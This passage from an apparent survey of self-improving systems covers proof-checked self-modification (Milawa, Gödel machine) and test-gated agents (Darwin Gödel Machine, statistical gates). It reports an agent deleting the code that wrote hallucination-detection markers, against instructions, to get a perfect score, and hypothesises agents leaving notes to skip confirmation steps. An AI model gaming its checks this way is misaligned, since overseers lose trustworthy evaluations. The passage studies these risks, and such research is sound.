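| 9 | unconditional rewriting | 129 | 7 minutes |
| 11 | all remaining proof tactics | 27 | 3 minutes |

The fidelity proof for level 2 could use only the original rules, and Davis and Myreen had seriously doubted that such a proof was practical. It took 4,188 theorems and 1.7 gigabytes, and the proofs for all levels take 8.4 gigabytes.

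The kernel also has to ensure that the checker it runs matches the one in the fidelity claim, because the claim is about a function in Milawa's logic, while the computer runs a Lisp program. When the user defines a function, the kernel creates the logical function and the Lisp program from the same definition. It also prevents the user from redefining kernel functions.

Milawa can't prove the remaining premise, that its own logic proves only true statements. Davis and Myreen proved this premise in HOL4, a proof assistant with a stronger logic. They also proved that the kernel follows Milawa's logic and that Jitawa, their verified Lisp system, runs the kernel correctly. Their final theorem is a Hoare triple about x86 machine code, by which Jitawa running Milawa, for any input, either stops with an error message or prints only true statements.

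A system that always stopped with an error would also satisfy this triple. To show that this system does more, they ran all the replacements on Jitawa, which took five days. One still has to trust HOL4, the processor model, the hardware, the C routines for input and output, and about 400 lines of unverified C and assembly code that start the system. The proof exposed two minor bugs in a kernel that many careful people had read, though neither seems to have allowed a false statement to be proved.

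Milawa's specification is unusually convenient because the definition of a theorem never changes and a new checker is either faithful to the old one or not. Most self-improving programs are meant to get better at tasks that are much less precisely defined.

### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, introduced in *Gödel Machines* (2003), rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code and a *utility function*, a formula that scores outcomes. Schmidhuber's paper *2006* (2007) says that the axioms also include whatever is known about the environment. Part of the program searches systematically for a new program together with a proof that switching to it increases expected utility, and makes the switch when it finds both.

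A rewrite may change or delete any part of the code, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber argues that each rewrite is globally optimal because the machine must first prove that switching now is better than continuing to search, which might turn up a better rewrite. This optimality is relative to the axioms and the utility function, so a rewrite proved optimal under a badly chosen utility function still pursues the wrong goal.

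Proving benefit is much harder than proving that a program meets S. Both require knowing what the code does in the model of the machine, but proving benefit also requires knowing how the world will respond for as long as the machine runs. If the new version's value depends on later proofs in the same theory being right, Löb's theorem becomes a problem again.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider it impossible in practice to prove that a change to an agent's code will improve the agent. Even a new testing tool, for example, may or may not help a coding agent, depending on how the underlying language model was trained. Their system therefore tests changes instead.

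It starts with an archive that contains one simple coding agent, written in Python and powered by a language model that stays fixed. The agent has a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
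3. The system tests the resulting agent, first on 10 programming tasks and then, if it does well, on more.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks in a sample from SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems, up from 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, another benchmark, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents' changes to themselves included better editing tools and a routine that makes several attempts and picks the best. The gains carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that the search had not used. With it, the original agent solved 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%.

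Some of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their parents. A gate that required an improvement at every step would have rejected them, which suggests that a strict gate can prevent progress. Two comparison runs did worse, one in which the original agent made all the changes and another that kept only the latest version.

Zhang's team kept the archive and the selection of parents out of the agents' reach, but this didn't protect the scoring in a further experiment, which aimed to stop agents from inventing the output of tools they had never run. The code that ran the tools put special markers in the log, and a hidden scoring function looked for those markers in the model's own text, where they would mean that the model had made up a tool result. One agent removed the code that writes the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the scoring function found nothing and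 gave it a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. Another agent reached 1.67 by inventing fewer tool results.

The agent in this case could not alter the scoring function, but it could edit the code that produced the function's evidence. A gate that checks proofs about the new source text avoids this particular weakness. Cheating was more common when the agents could see the scoring functions. Zhang's team ran everything in a sandbox with time limits and found no sign of malicious behaviour.

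Later systems make more of the process editable. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a system from the same year that can rewrite its own self-modification procedure. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) surveys related systems, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents with a measure based on whole lines of descent, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

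### Gates that can make mistakes

A gate that relies on tests will sometimes accept a bad change. If every change carries the same independent risk, the gate will almost certainly accept a bad one eventually.

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) limit the total risk instead. Their gate accepts a change only on statistical evidence of improvement, and the error probabilities allowed for each change add up to a fixed total. If the total is 5%, the first change might get 2.5%, the next 1.25%, and so on. The probability of ever accepting a change that doesn't improve the score is then at most 5%, as long as each test is valid. Later changes need stronger evidence, so they require more testing and the gate rejects more real improvements.

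*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) expresses this tension as two conditions. The probabilities of accepting an unsafe change must have a finite sum, and the probabilities of accepting a good one must have an infinite sum, or the system will eventually stop improving. A sound proof checker meets the first condition because it never accepts a violation of S, but it may not accept enough good changes to meet the second.

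*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and reject everything else. The proof uses a candidate that contains a copy of the gate and runs it on itself, then performs badly if the result is "accept" and well if it is "reject". Either decision is then wrong. Gates that check proofs resolve this by rejecting some good programs. Checking every candidate does work if their number is known and finite and each gets a limited test, but "improvement" then means only a better score on that test.

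*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) applies machine-checked proofs to the gate that accepts or rejects a program's changes to itself. The program cannot edit this gate, and the proofs cover five invariants for all 72 inputs that the gate can receive. One invariant is that the gate accepts a change only after a strict, verified gain and a successful attack test. Another is that the model's confidence in its own answers doesn't count as evidence. In one run, a small model's accuracy on unseen tasks rose from 20% to 70%, and the gate rejected a planted candidate that had only become more confident.

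The gate has only 72 possible inputs, so these must be short summaries of test results rather than the candidate's code. The proof therefore shows that the gate follows its rules, but any evidence that the candidate is good has to come from the tests.

### Changes that S does not describe

Even a perfect gate enforces only S, which describes program states. The goals of an agent built on a language model are partly written in a prompt, which a verifier treats as a string of characters. S can require the next version to keep that string exactly. But if a rewrite may rephrase the prompt, no condition on the characters can express that the new wording means the same thing. An unchanged prompt can also have new effects. "Keep the user's costs low" is harmless for an agent that compares prices, but a later version that can also cancel contracts might cancel the user's health insurance.

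A new version may also have the same source but different model weights. A proof that holds whatever the model returns can't distinguish a helpful model from one trained to deceive. Zhang's team kept the model fixed but imagined later agents rewriting their own training scripts. One could prove that such a script finishes and writes only to the weights file, but nobody knows how to write a postcondition requiring the resulting model to be honest.

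An agent's behavior can change even when its program does not. Suppose an agent reads a shared page whenever it starts, and during one run it writes "skip the confirmation step, users find it annoying" on that page. Its next run may behave differently, although there was no new source for the gate to check. The developers could make the page read-only or require confirmation in code. But if they let the agent keep free-form notes, the effect of a note depends on how the model interprets it, which cannot be described in S.
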